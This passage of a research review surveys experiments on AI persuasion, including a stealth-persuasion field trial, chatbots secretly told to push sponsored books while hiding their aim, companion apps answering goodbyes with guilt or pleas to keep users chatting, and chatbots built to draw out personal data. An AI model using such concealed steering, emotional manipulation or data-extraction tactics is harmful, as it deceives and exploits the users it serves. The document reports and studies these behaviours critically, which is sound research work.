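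| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human.

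The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but they did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by about 4 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length was more effective. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Because speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, this result can't show which of them mattered. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims correlated more closely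 with persuasion than the number of words did.

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the talking agents in Rosenberg's scenarios would take two minutes to give a 294-word reply. A voice assistant, or a virtual couple at the next table in a coffeehouse, could hardly deliver facts at the rate that gave the written chatbots their lead. Speech might have other advantages, such as rapport, but these experiments only covered text.

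Chen and colleagues found mixed evidence that facts make chatbots more persuasive. Asking for facts raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When they had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, the use of sources and numbers had no detectable link with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest link. These may not have caused the changes, since a chatbot may only suggest signing a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. The drop for GPT-5, however, came from a randomised comparison, which shows that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so.

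AI can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Because the sums were tiny and the cause was good, the result is little evidence of whether AI could talk people out of their life savings, but it does show that AI can affect what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire.

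### How long do the changes last?

Most of the effect fades within a month. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues still showed 36 to 42% of the original change. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the change in their participants lasted more than a month.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues has the longest follow-up, at 5 to 10 months. By then, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

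Those figures suggest that the change fades more slowly over time and that a small part of it lasts. If 40% of a change survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, yet roughly 15% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because it combines different models and participants, and the true effect at follow-up could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

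How much this matters depends on the deployer's goal. Someone who wants to shift public opinion would need to repeatedly renew the effect, and nobody has shown how well that works. A seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. In the charity experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on what donors gave when they received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, but they had already made their first donation.

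### Do people have these conversations in ordinary life?

Nearly all this evidence comes from studies that paid people to discuss a topic they had not chosen. At home, most people rarely talk to a chatbot about politics, and they can end the conversation if it starts lecturing them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this might be the main limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

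Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

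The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

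One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations with the hidden-persuasion group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw one. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on work and money, which people do ask about. Other subjects would have come up far less often, since immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. According to Anthropic's usage figures, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand asked for advice on how to vote.

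The rarity of the hidden mentions explains only part of their small effect. Among people who received the argument at least once because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, however, so the difference may have another cause.

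The hidden persuasion also made users slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. But they still trusted it as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, so a company might well accept these drawbacks.

A more determined company could probably change people's views more than Velez and colleagues did. They told the assistant to be subtle, and they changed only its system prompt, without any post-training for persuasion. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which probably made persuasion easier. They would expect even smaller effects in a heated election. Still, a shift of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close race.

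The most worrying result about predatory AI comes from a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and, for some participants, secretly instructed it to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A concealed slant can therefore shift opinions when the user is already talking about the subject.

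People seldom discuss politics with a chatbot unless a researcher pays them to, but they often ask one about products they might buy, such as boilers. Experiments on shopping are therefore a better guide to predatory selling than the field trial on basic income.

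## Can a chatbot steer purchases without the buyer noticing?

It can, at least when the product is a free e-book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and let each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked Kindle titles costing $2.99 to $10. The researchers' software secretly chose a random fifth of the books each person saw to count as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore as good and as expensive as the rest on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

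One group used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that offered five books at a time, one of them sponsored. It ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek V3.2.

In the placement version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion version, the researchers instructed the model in its system prompt to nudge users strongly towards the sponsored book and never disclose this. The labelled version kept the sales instructions without the secrecy. Participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. In the concealed version, the model also had to stop users from noticing its aim, for instance by describing all five books at similar length. The persuasion and concealed versions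 were predatory because they hid the chatbot's goal.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Above chance, per 100 shoppers | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.5 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
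| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

### The effect on 100 shoppers

If 100 people shop with the persuasive chatbot, about 61 choose a sponsored book, compared with 20 by chance. So the chatbot redirects about 41 of the 80 who would otherwise have chosen something else. Putting the sponsored book first in a neutral chat redirects about seven. The search page redirects about two, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

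The difference between the search page and the neutral chat was also small enough to be due to chance. Shopping by conversation therefore made little difference unless the chatbot was given a sales goal. Telling it to hide that goal halved its effect to about 21 shoppers in 100, still three times the effect of placement.

The models promoted sponsored books mainly through emphasis. They used superlatives or emotional language for these books 96 percentage points more often than for the others, and linked them to the user's tastes 65 points more often. They more often gave the other books caveats (by 55 points) or a flat description with no reason to read them (by 42 points). Provably false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points. A shopper who checked the facts would have caught few outright lies, but the models often made claims about a sponsored book's reputation that the catalogue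 didn't support.

Disparaging or neglecting the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, and nearly every sponsored book was praised, so the effect of praise is hard to measure. But it suggests why shoppers noticed so little, since a dull description of a rival book just makes the book seem dull and is less likely than praise to make them suspect a sales pitch.

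### How many people noticed?

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who reported bias ticked the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked one sponsored and one unsponsored book scored 50%. Everyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The persuasive chatbot's 17.9% is an average score, not the share of people who noticed its bias. It is low mostly because 78% of people reported no bias. Those who did report bias usually knew where it was, with an average score of 80%.

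In the concealed version, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11.7% on the search page. The people who reported bias on the search page were hardly better than chance at identifying the sponsored books, so some shoppers will probably say they noticed bias whatever the system does. In the concealed version, those who reported bias still scored 68% on average. A few people can evidently detect even concealed promotion, but a sponsor could do without their purchases.

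### The book or a dollar

The researchers then offered each participant a dollar in exchange for the book. About a third kept it: 33.1% after using the search page, 30.3% after the neutral chat, and 37.6% to 38.7% after the three kinds of persuasion. These differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had produced real conviction, because people who had given in to pressure would have been more willing to take the money.

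People whom the chatbot had steered valued their book no less than other participants did, but participants generally didn't value the books much. The average catalogue price was $7.40, yet most participants preferred a dollar to their book, and nearly everyone in a pilot took $2 instead. People are easier to persuade when they care so little about the choice. The book was also free, and the researchers had asked participants not to look up the titles elsewhere, whereas a careful person would do that kind of research before buying something like a boiler.

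Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment lost little by being steered, because the software picked sponsored books at random from a list of favourites. A real sponsor, however, may promote a product because it is overpriced. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Addison Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after gentle encouragement from the operator. That test is also better evidence that models will follow such instructions, because Salvi and colleagues told their models, in the versions that hid the sponsorship, that the participants had consented to deception.

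Finally, the researchers explained what they had been testing, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. Of the roughly 716 people who had kept their book the first time, 97, or about one in seven, now took the dollar. Seventeen people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. In the three persuasion versions, 73 of about 461 people gave up their book, or nearly one in six, compared with 10 of about 133 on the search page. These figures include people whose book was not sponsored, who had less reason to reconsider.

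Most people who wanted their book still wanted it once they knew about the promotion. But again, only a dollar was at stake. Someone who took out a loan on a chatbot's advice might react quite differently to the same news.

### Does a "Sponsored" label help?

The label and the warning together lowered the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The chatbot redirected about 35 of every 100 shoppers instead of 41, so the two disclosures removed only 14% of its effect.

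That reduction was not statistically significant, but labels could still help. Allowing for the number of comparisons, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily miss a difference of six. Even a reduction of 15.2 points would leave the chatbot redirecting 26 shoppers in 100.

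The results for individual models show how uncertain the estimate is. With the disclosure, sponsored choices fell by 3 to 14 points for four of the models, but for GPT-5.2 they rose from 47.6% to 60.0%. Without GPT-5.2, the average reduction would be about 10 points, but there was no reason to exclude it in advance. Each of these figures rests on only about 80 people, so the rise for GPT-5.2 may well be noise.

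The design has two other weaknesses. Participants got the label and the warning together, so the experiment can't show what either does alone. The unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, so the comparison relies on the two groups being alike.

A label might do little because it doesn't change the sales pitch. The models in the labelled version still wrote 64 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Only 39.9% of this group said they had noticed bias, although all had read the warning. Some may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be bias, so the figure doesn't reliably measure how many saw the label.

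Other evidence on disclosure is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent before the conversation reduces its persuasive effect. Of the participants who received this disclosure, 79% remembered it. Nearly all of those who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI remembered the label, but it can't have taught them much, since 98% of the people who saw no label also knew that they had talked to an AI. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that users often fail to recognise adverts inside chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them. Disclosure probably helps somewhat, but a law that relied on it would leave much of the effect in place.

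Shoppers may do better by asking the chatbot for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, this was the most effective user request, cutting sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The request takes about thirty tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). A table puts prices side by side, which leaves less room to praise one option and say nothing about another. It can't help with options that the operator has left out, though, and people who suspect nothing may not think to ask for one.

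### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, they earned revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

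According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only adults on the Free and Go plans see adverts, and Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI labels each advert, separates it from the answer, and promises that advertising does not influence the answer. During the test, the company also kept adverts out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

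OpenAI targets adverts using the topic of the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, past chats. Advertisers never see the chats, only totals such as views and clicks, and users can turn personalisation off. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs an auction and places the advert. This resembles the sensing step in Rosenberg's feedback loop, but the system uses what it learns to choose the advert and, according to OpenAI, not to shape the answer.

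Other companies have made different choices. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) collected the official policies as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid adverts | Position | Use of conversations for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Below the answer | Current topic, and past chats where settings allow |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer | The whole conversation in a session |
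| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Above, below or, in some countries, within the overview | Existing search-advertising signals |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in chats | None disclosed | May personalise adverts across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products | Unpaid product cards | None described |
| Claude | Ruled out | None | None, as there are no adverts |

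Copilot comes closest to mixing advertising with conversation, because an "ad voice" introduces each advert by explaining its connection to what the user has been discussing. Under Meta's policy, a question to its assistant may affect what the user sees later on another Meta platform, so a chat can serve advertising even if it contains no adverts. Qiu and Mei found no official description of advertising inside the Gemini app, Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat, but this does not mean the companies have promised to keep them free of it.

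In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no answers influenced by advertisers, and no product placements that the user did not request. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep, where an assistant funded by advertising would have a reason to look for a sale instead of just looking into the causes. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled adverts would reward a company for keeping people chatting longer than they need to. The promise also suits Anthropic's business model, because the company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Anthropic says only that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy.

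The bookshop experiment gives little reason to object to adverts like OpenAI's, which are labelled and sit outside the answer. In the experiment, even an unlabelled sponsored book at the front of the list made little difference as long as the chatbot described it neutrally. The worry is more about how chatbot advertising might develop. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, but it has not said what these would be. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual advert that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image, which still keeps advertising out of the answer. A sponsor's own sales agent, talking to users inside ChatGPT, would be much closer to what Salvi and colleagues tested.

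### Do real assistants slant their answers?

There is no public evidence that any major assistant secretly favours paying advertisers in its answers, as the experiment's chatbot did. Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented system that auctions space inside generated text, although researchers have proposed several ways to do it. Emma Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT's adverts in 2026 and found that they appeared below the response, separate from its text. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues write in *Ads for Agents* (2026) that they know of no other audit of real chatbot advertising.

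This is reassuring about where the adverts are, but a slanted answer would contain no advert. An outsider who read one of the experiment's concealed recommendations would typically see five book descriptions, one of them more enthusiastic than the others and, on average, 29 words longer, despite the instruction to keep the lengths similar. To detect the slant, the outsider would need many such answers and a record of who had paid. OpenAI's statement that adverts don't influence answers may well be true, but for now the public mostly has to trust the company on this.

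Much less is known about the chatbots that individual shops and lenders run on their own websites, because Qiu and Mei covered only mainstream assistants. A shop can use a system prompt like the ones in the experiment to favour its most profitable products, without an advertising auction. Consumer law already restricts hidden advertising in many places, but it can be enforced only if somebody notices the advertising.

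Paid content can also enter an answer through external tools. Many assistants use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to look things up with such tools, for example a shop's product search. Whoever runs the tool can put a sponsored product or a commission-earning link into the results the model reads before it answers. An assistant could therefore pass on a paid recommendation even if its maker sells no advertising, earns nothing from the recommendation and doesn't know about it.

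In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 such tool servers that were open to the public. Only 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of adverts. Servers that require a login could not be checked, so the true number is higher. Of the 6,499 adverts the researchers examined, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for. The adverts changed when a query expressed a wish to buy, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

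Even a properly labelled advert may reach the user without its label, because the model receives the label as ordinary text and can leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

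## How can a chatbot exploit attachment and trust?

Besides sales and votes, a deployer might want a user's time or personal information. Makers of companion chatbots, which are meant to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user, mostly earn their money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts, so they benefit when people stay longer. Anybody who runs a chatbot may also profit from what users reveal about themselves. Some users of companion chatbots are deeply attached to them. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an earlier study by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas found that about half of the users of Replika, a popular companion app, had a romantic relationship with their companion.

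### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, so the company can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12 to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

They then tested six widely used companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

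On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai, Replika and Talkie in between. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

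To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

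| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

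The study is best known for the claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement up to 14 times. That figure is for messages sent, and it is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. That is little time to lose in one evening, but a companion could do the same thing every night.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious. The more forceful replies made some people angry enough to answer back, and many others stayed to be polite. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

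Attachment was not necessary either. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. These results show that a companion can delay a stranger's exit, but not what a plea would do to somebody who has talked to the same companion every day for a year. Guilt might matter much more in that case. Such a user may face pleas like the one quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), in which a chatbot appealed to "the love that we shared".

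### How the tactics could arise without anyone writing them

De Freitas and colleagues don't know where the manipulative replies came from. A developer may have asked for them in a system prompt, but they could also appear without such an instruction in at least three ways.

A company could select such goodbyes by testing, without anyone reading them. Suppose it compares two versions of a companion, one that hints at something unsaid in 5% of its goodbyes and one that does so in 10%. If each hint adds 82 seconds, as in the experiment, the second version gains an average of about four seconds per goodbye. With the spread of times in the experiment, a few thousand goodbyes for each version would usually be enough to detect the difference, and Chai and Replika each have millions of active users. The company keeps the second version because its sessions are longer, so the next round of testing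 starts from a companion that hints twice as often.

Post-training could have the same result. Language models learn from text that includes many clingy lovers and reluctant partings, so a model will occasionally produce a needy or teasing goodbye without being instructed to. If the developer rewards replies after which users stay longer, the model will produce these goodbyes more often.

The third route is role-play. The researchers talked to popular characters that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offered them. A character written as a jealous boyfriend would object to anyone leaving, and some users choose him for that reason. The audit did not distinguish objections that were part of the fiction from an app's attempts to keep its users.

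The mix of tactics is weak evidence that the companies did not carefully optimise for time spent. The hint, which kept people longest in the experiment, appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the plea, which kept them for the shortest time, appeared in 21%. But a plea may work better on attached users than on strangers, and any tests the companies ran would have been on their own users.

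Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave like this, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to prove that its business model is the reason.

Whatever their origin, most of these replies fit what *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit. They are a kind of dark pattern, an interface design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. The hint is the most commercially attractive of these replies because it did not significantly increase readers' desire to quit. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would see no reason to remove it.

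### Drawing out private information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to disclose more than they otherwise would. They built four versions that differed only in their system prompts. A benign version simply chatted. The second asked openly for personal details, and the third helped with whatever the person wanted before asking. The fourth, a sympathetic version, also helped and asked, but it offered emotional support and shared experiences in return.

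Each of 502 people talked to one version of the chatbot, running on one of three open models. They thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards they learned its real purpose and could withdraw their data. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation.

The benign chatbot collected almost no personal information from most people, partly because it rarely asked for any. All three malicious versions collected significantly more, though the sympathetic one collected less than the two blunter ones. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions or income less often.

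These totals include false details. One person asked to go by "Knight", and another gave a name but said it was fictitious. The researchers checked a sample of participants' conversations against the records of Prolific, the platform that had recruited them, and confirmed 40 cases of fake data. The two blunter versions received 33 of these, the sympathetic one four and the benign one three. So the sympathetic chatbot collected fewer details than the blunter ones, but they were more likely to be true. The study doesn't establish which version collected the most true details.

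The sympathetic version raised less suspicion even though it asked for personal data about as often as the blunter two. Participants trusted it as much as the benign chatbot and thought its questions just as relevant, probably because the questions followed from what the person had just said and so looked like a good listener's interest. The version that helped first was clumsier, asking for name and age when somebody wanted advice about changing jobs. People expressed discomfort in 19% of conversations with that version and in 34% of those with the openly inquisitive one, where one participant felt "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot, although a few people found its shared experiences fake.

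People also seem to disclose more personal data in conversation than on a form. When the researchers offered people a more personalised chat if they first filled in a form, only 24% gave any personal data, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. People probably find it harder to refuse when a chatbot that has just helped them asks for one thing at a time.

The participants were paid and knew they were in a study, which may have made them less careful than they would be with an unknown app. But they had only one conversation, whereas a companion chatbot can spread its questions over months, and its users expect it to ask about their lives.

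Private data could be used to build the persuasion profiles that Rosenberg fears. But personal details added little to political persuasion, so the more immediate dangers are probably fraud, blackmail and the sale of the data.

### Do people check a trusted chatbot less?

If attachment leads to trust, and trust makes people check less, then a companion chatbot could weaken its users' defences before it tries to persuade them of anything. No experiment covered here tests the whole chain on people attached to a companion, but several test parts of it.

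In the randomised experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), talking to a chatbot that acted as though it wanted a relationship made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 percentage points. The effect was largest when the chatbot was only moderately relationship-seeking. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people's perceptions of their own AI companion predicted how they saw a new, generic chatbot. Attachment to one chatbot may carry over to others, or some people may just be inclined to see all chatbots in a similar way.

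Most of the evidence on how trust relates to checking a chatbot's answers comes from factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. People were free to look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they trusted chatbots in general, and much less on the particular answer. This supports a link between trust and checking, but the researchers measured trust only after the task, when the experience of checking might have changed it.

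For some participants, the chatbot wrapped the same answers in praise, friendly phrases and emojis. These people agreed with its wrong answers more often.

A larger experiment by the same three researchers suggests the opposite. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people to judge a fictional city's budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Praise and emojis made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and so did explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither.

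Warmth made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, 54 to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. The plain assistant was already very influential, which left less room for warmth to increase its influence.

The experiment also separated two kinds of trust. People who thought the assistant competent moved further from the experts, while those who trusted it emotionally moved less. The researchers again measured trust afterwards, so neither kind necessarily caused the shift. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people automatically believe a chatbot they are fond of. Someone may be attached to a companion and still not ask it about flood defences.

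Emojis are also a poor proxy for a relationship. Interviews capture one better, though they can't measure an effect. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 58.7% of the wrong answers they got from chatbots, even on questions with clear answers. One worker said "I didn't stop to think" about a friendly chatbot that had confirmed an answer.

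Two interview studies followed people who chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend. In the first, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), some of the 22 participants felt "pushed" when Day kept asking about their feelings. Participants learned only at the end that Day had a goal for each conversation. Some felt empowered by the discovery, while others were disenchanted and felt that somebody had been secretly directing the conversations.

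The second study, *AI and My Values* by Yun, Su and Wang (2026), drew on the same chats and nearly all the same people, so it is not independent evidence. Participants imagined how such a system could go wrong, and several of their worst cases involved using human-like warmth to persuade people, which the researchers call "weaponized empathy". They did not observe this, since Day was not trying to persuade anybody, but one episode suggests how it might work. An AI used a participant's chats to guess how he would answer a questionnaire about his values. He had rated the importance of his country's security at 5 out of 6. The AI guessed 2, and its only evidence was that he had never mentioned the subject. Its fluent explanation still made him doubt his own rating. He said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

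Trust in chatbots may already be so high that attachment can't raise it much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants persuaded people of false claims at least as often as true ones, after conversations averaging 1.2 minutes. Attachment could still matter for claims that people would normally question, such as a companion's opinion of the user's husband or its advice to buy something. Researchers could test this by having either an established user's own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot make the same false claim, then recording which users look it up.

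### Comfort and vulnerability

Companions can also do people good. In an earlier study by De Freitas and his colleagues, people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers say this line of research shows that companions relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether the companion starts to replace human company. The relief is still a real benefit, and a rule that made every companion cold would remove it along with the manipulation. The same researchers documented both the comfort and the manipulative replies to people saying goodbye. Both can easily occur in one app, where a lonely person who feels heard has more reason to stay when the companion asks.

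The experiments on goodbyes and disclosure did not test whether lonely people are the most vulnerable. In the steering-vector experiment, people who felt more distress at being separated from the AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship later, but this correlation may simply reflect how much they liked the AI.

Knowing about AI doesn't reliably protect people. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. In *Personalized to Persuade*, those who reported knowing more about AI had less faith in the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow it. Both studies used self-rated knowledge, which may partly reflect confidence. Agreeable people were less likely to follow the assistant, perhaps because they preferred to stay with the experts.

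The largest gap in the evidence concerns teenagers. The experiments on goodbyes, disclosure and warmth recruited only adults, so they can't show how a 14-year-old would respond to a companion that pressures them to stay in the conversation. Yet teenagers make up a large share of companion users, may be more susceptible to emotional influence, and are at the centre of the best-known lawsuit against a companion company.

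## Do people lose the capacity to judge, or only change their minds?

There is a lot of evidence that chatbots change people's minds, and much less that they weaken people's capacity to judge. People who change their minds after hearing a good argument are using their epistemic agency, so a changed belief is not a sign of lost agency.

Suppose a man thinks his old boiler will last another five years, but after talking to a heating company's chatbot, he thinks it will fail this winter. A survey before and after the conversation would show that his belief changed, but somebody would have to inspect the boiler to find out whether his new belief is less accurate. Whether he can still question and revise that belief would become clear only later, for example if an engineer found nothing wrong and he had to decide what to make of that. The chatbot might be right about the boiler but impress him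 so much that he stops checking anything it tells him, or it might fool him completely without weakening his judgement.

Most of the persuasion experiments measured only whether beliefs changed. The quiz in which Claude argued for wrong answers also measured accuracy. In the bookshop experiment, some people revised their choice and gave up their book at the end, but only after the researchers had told them about the promotion.

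### Distorted beliefs in everyday use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated and summarised the conversations. In a test, over 95% of the ratings were within one point of a human's on a four-point scale, which is a lenient standard.

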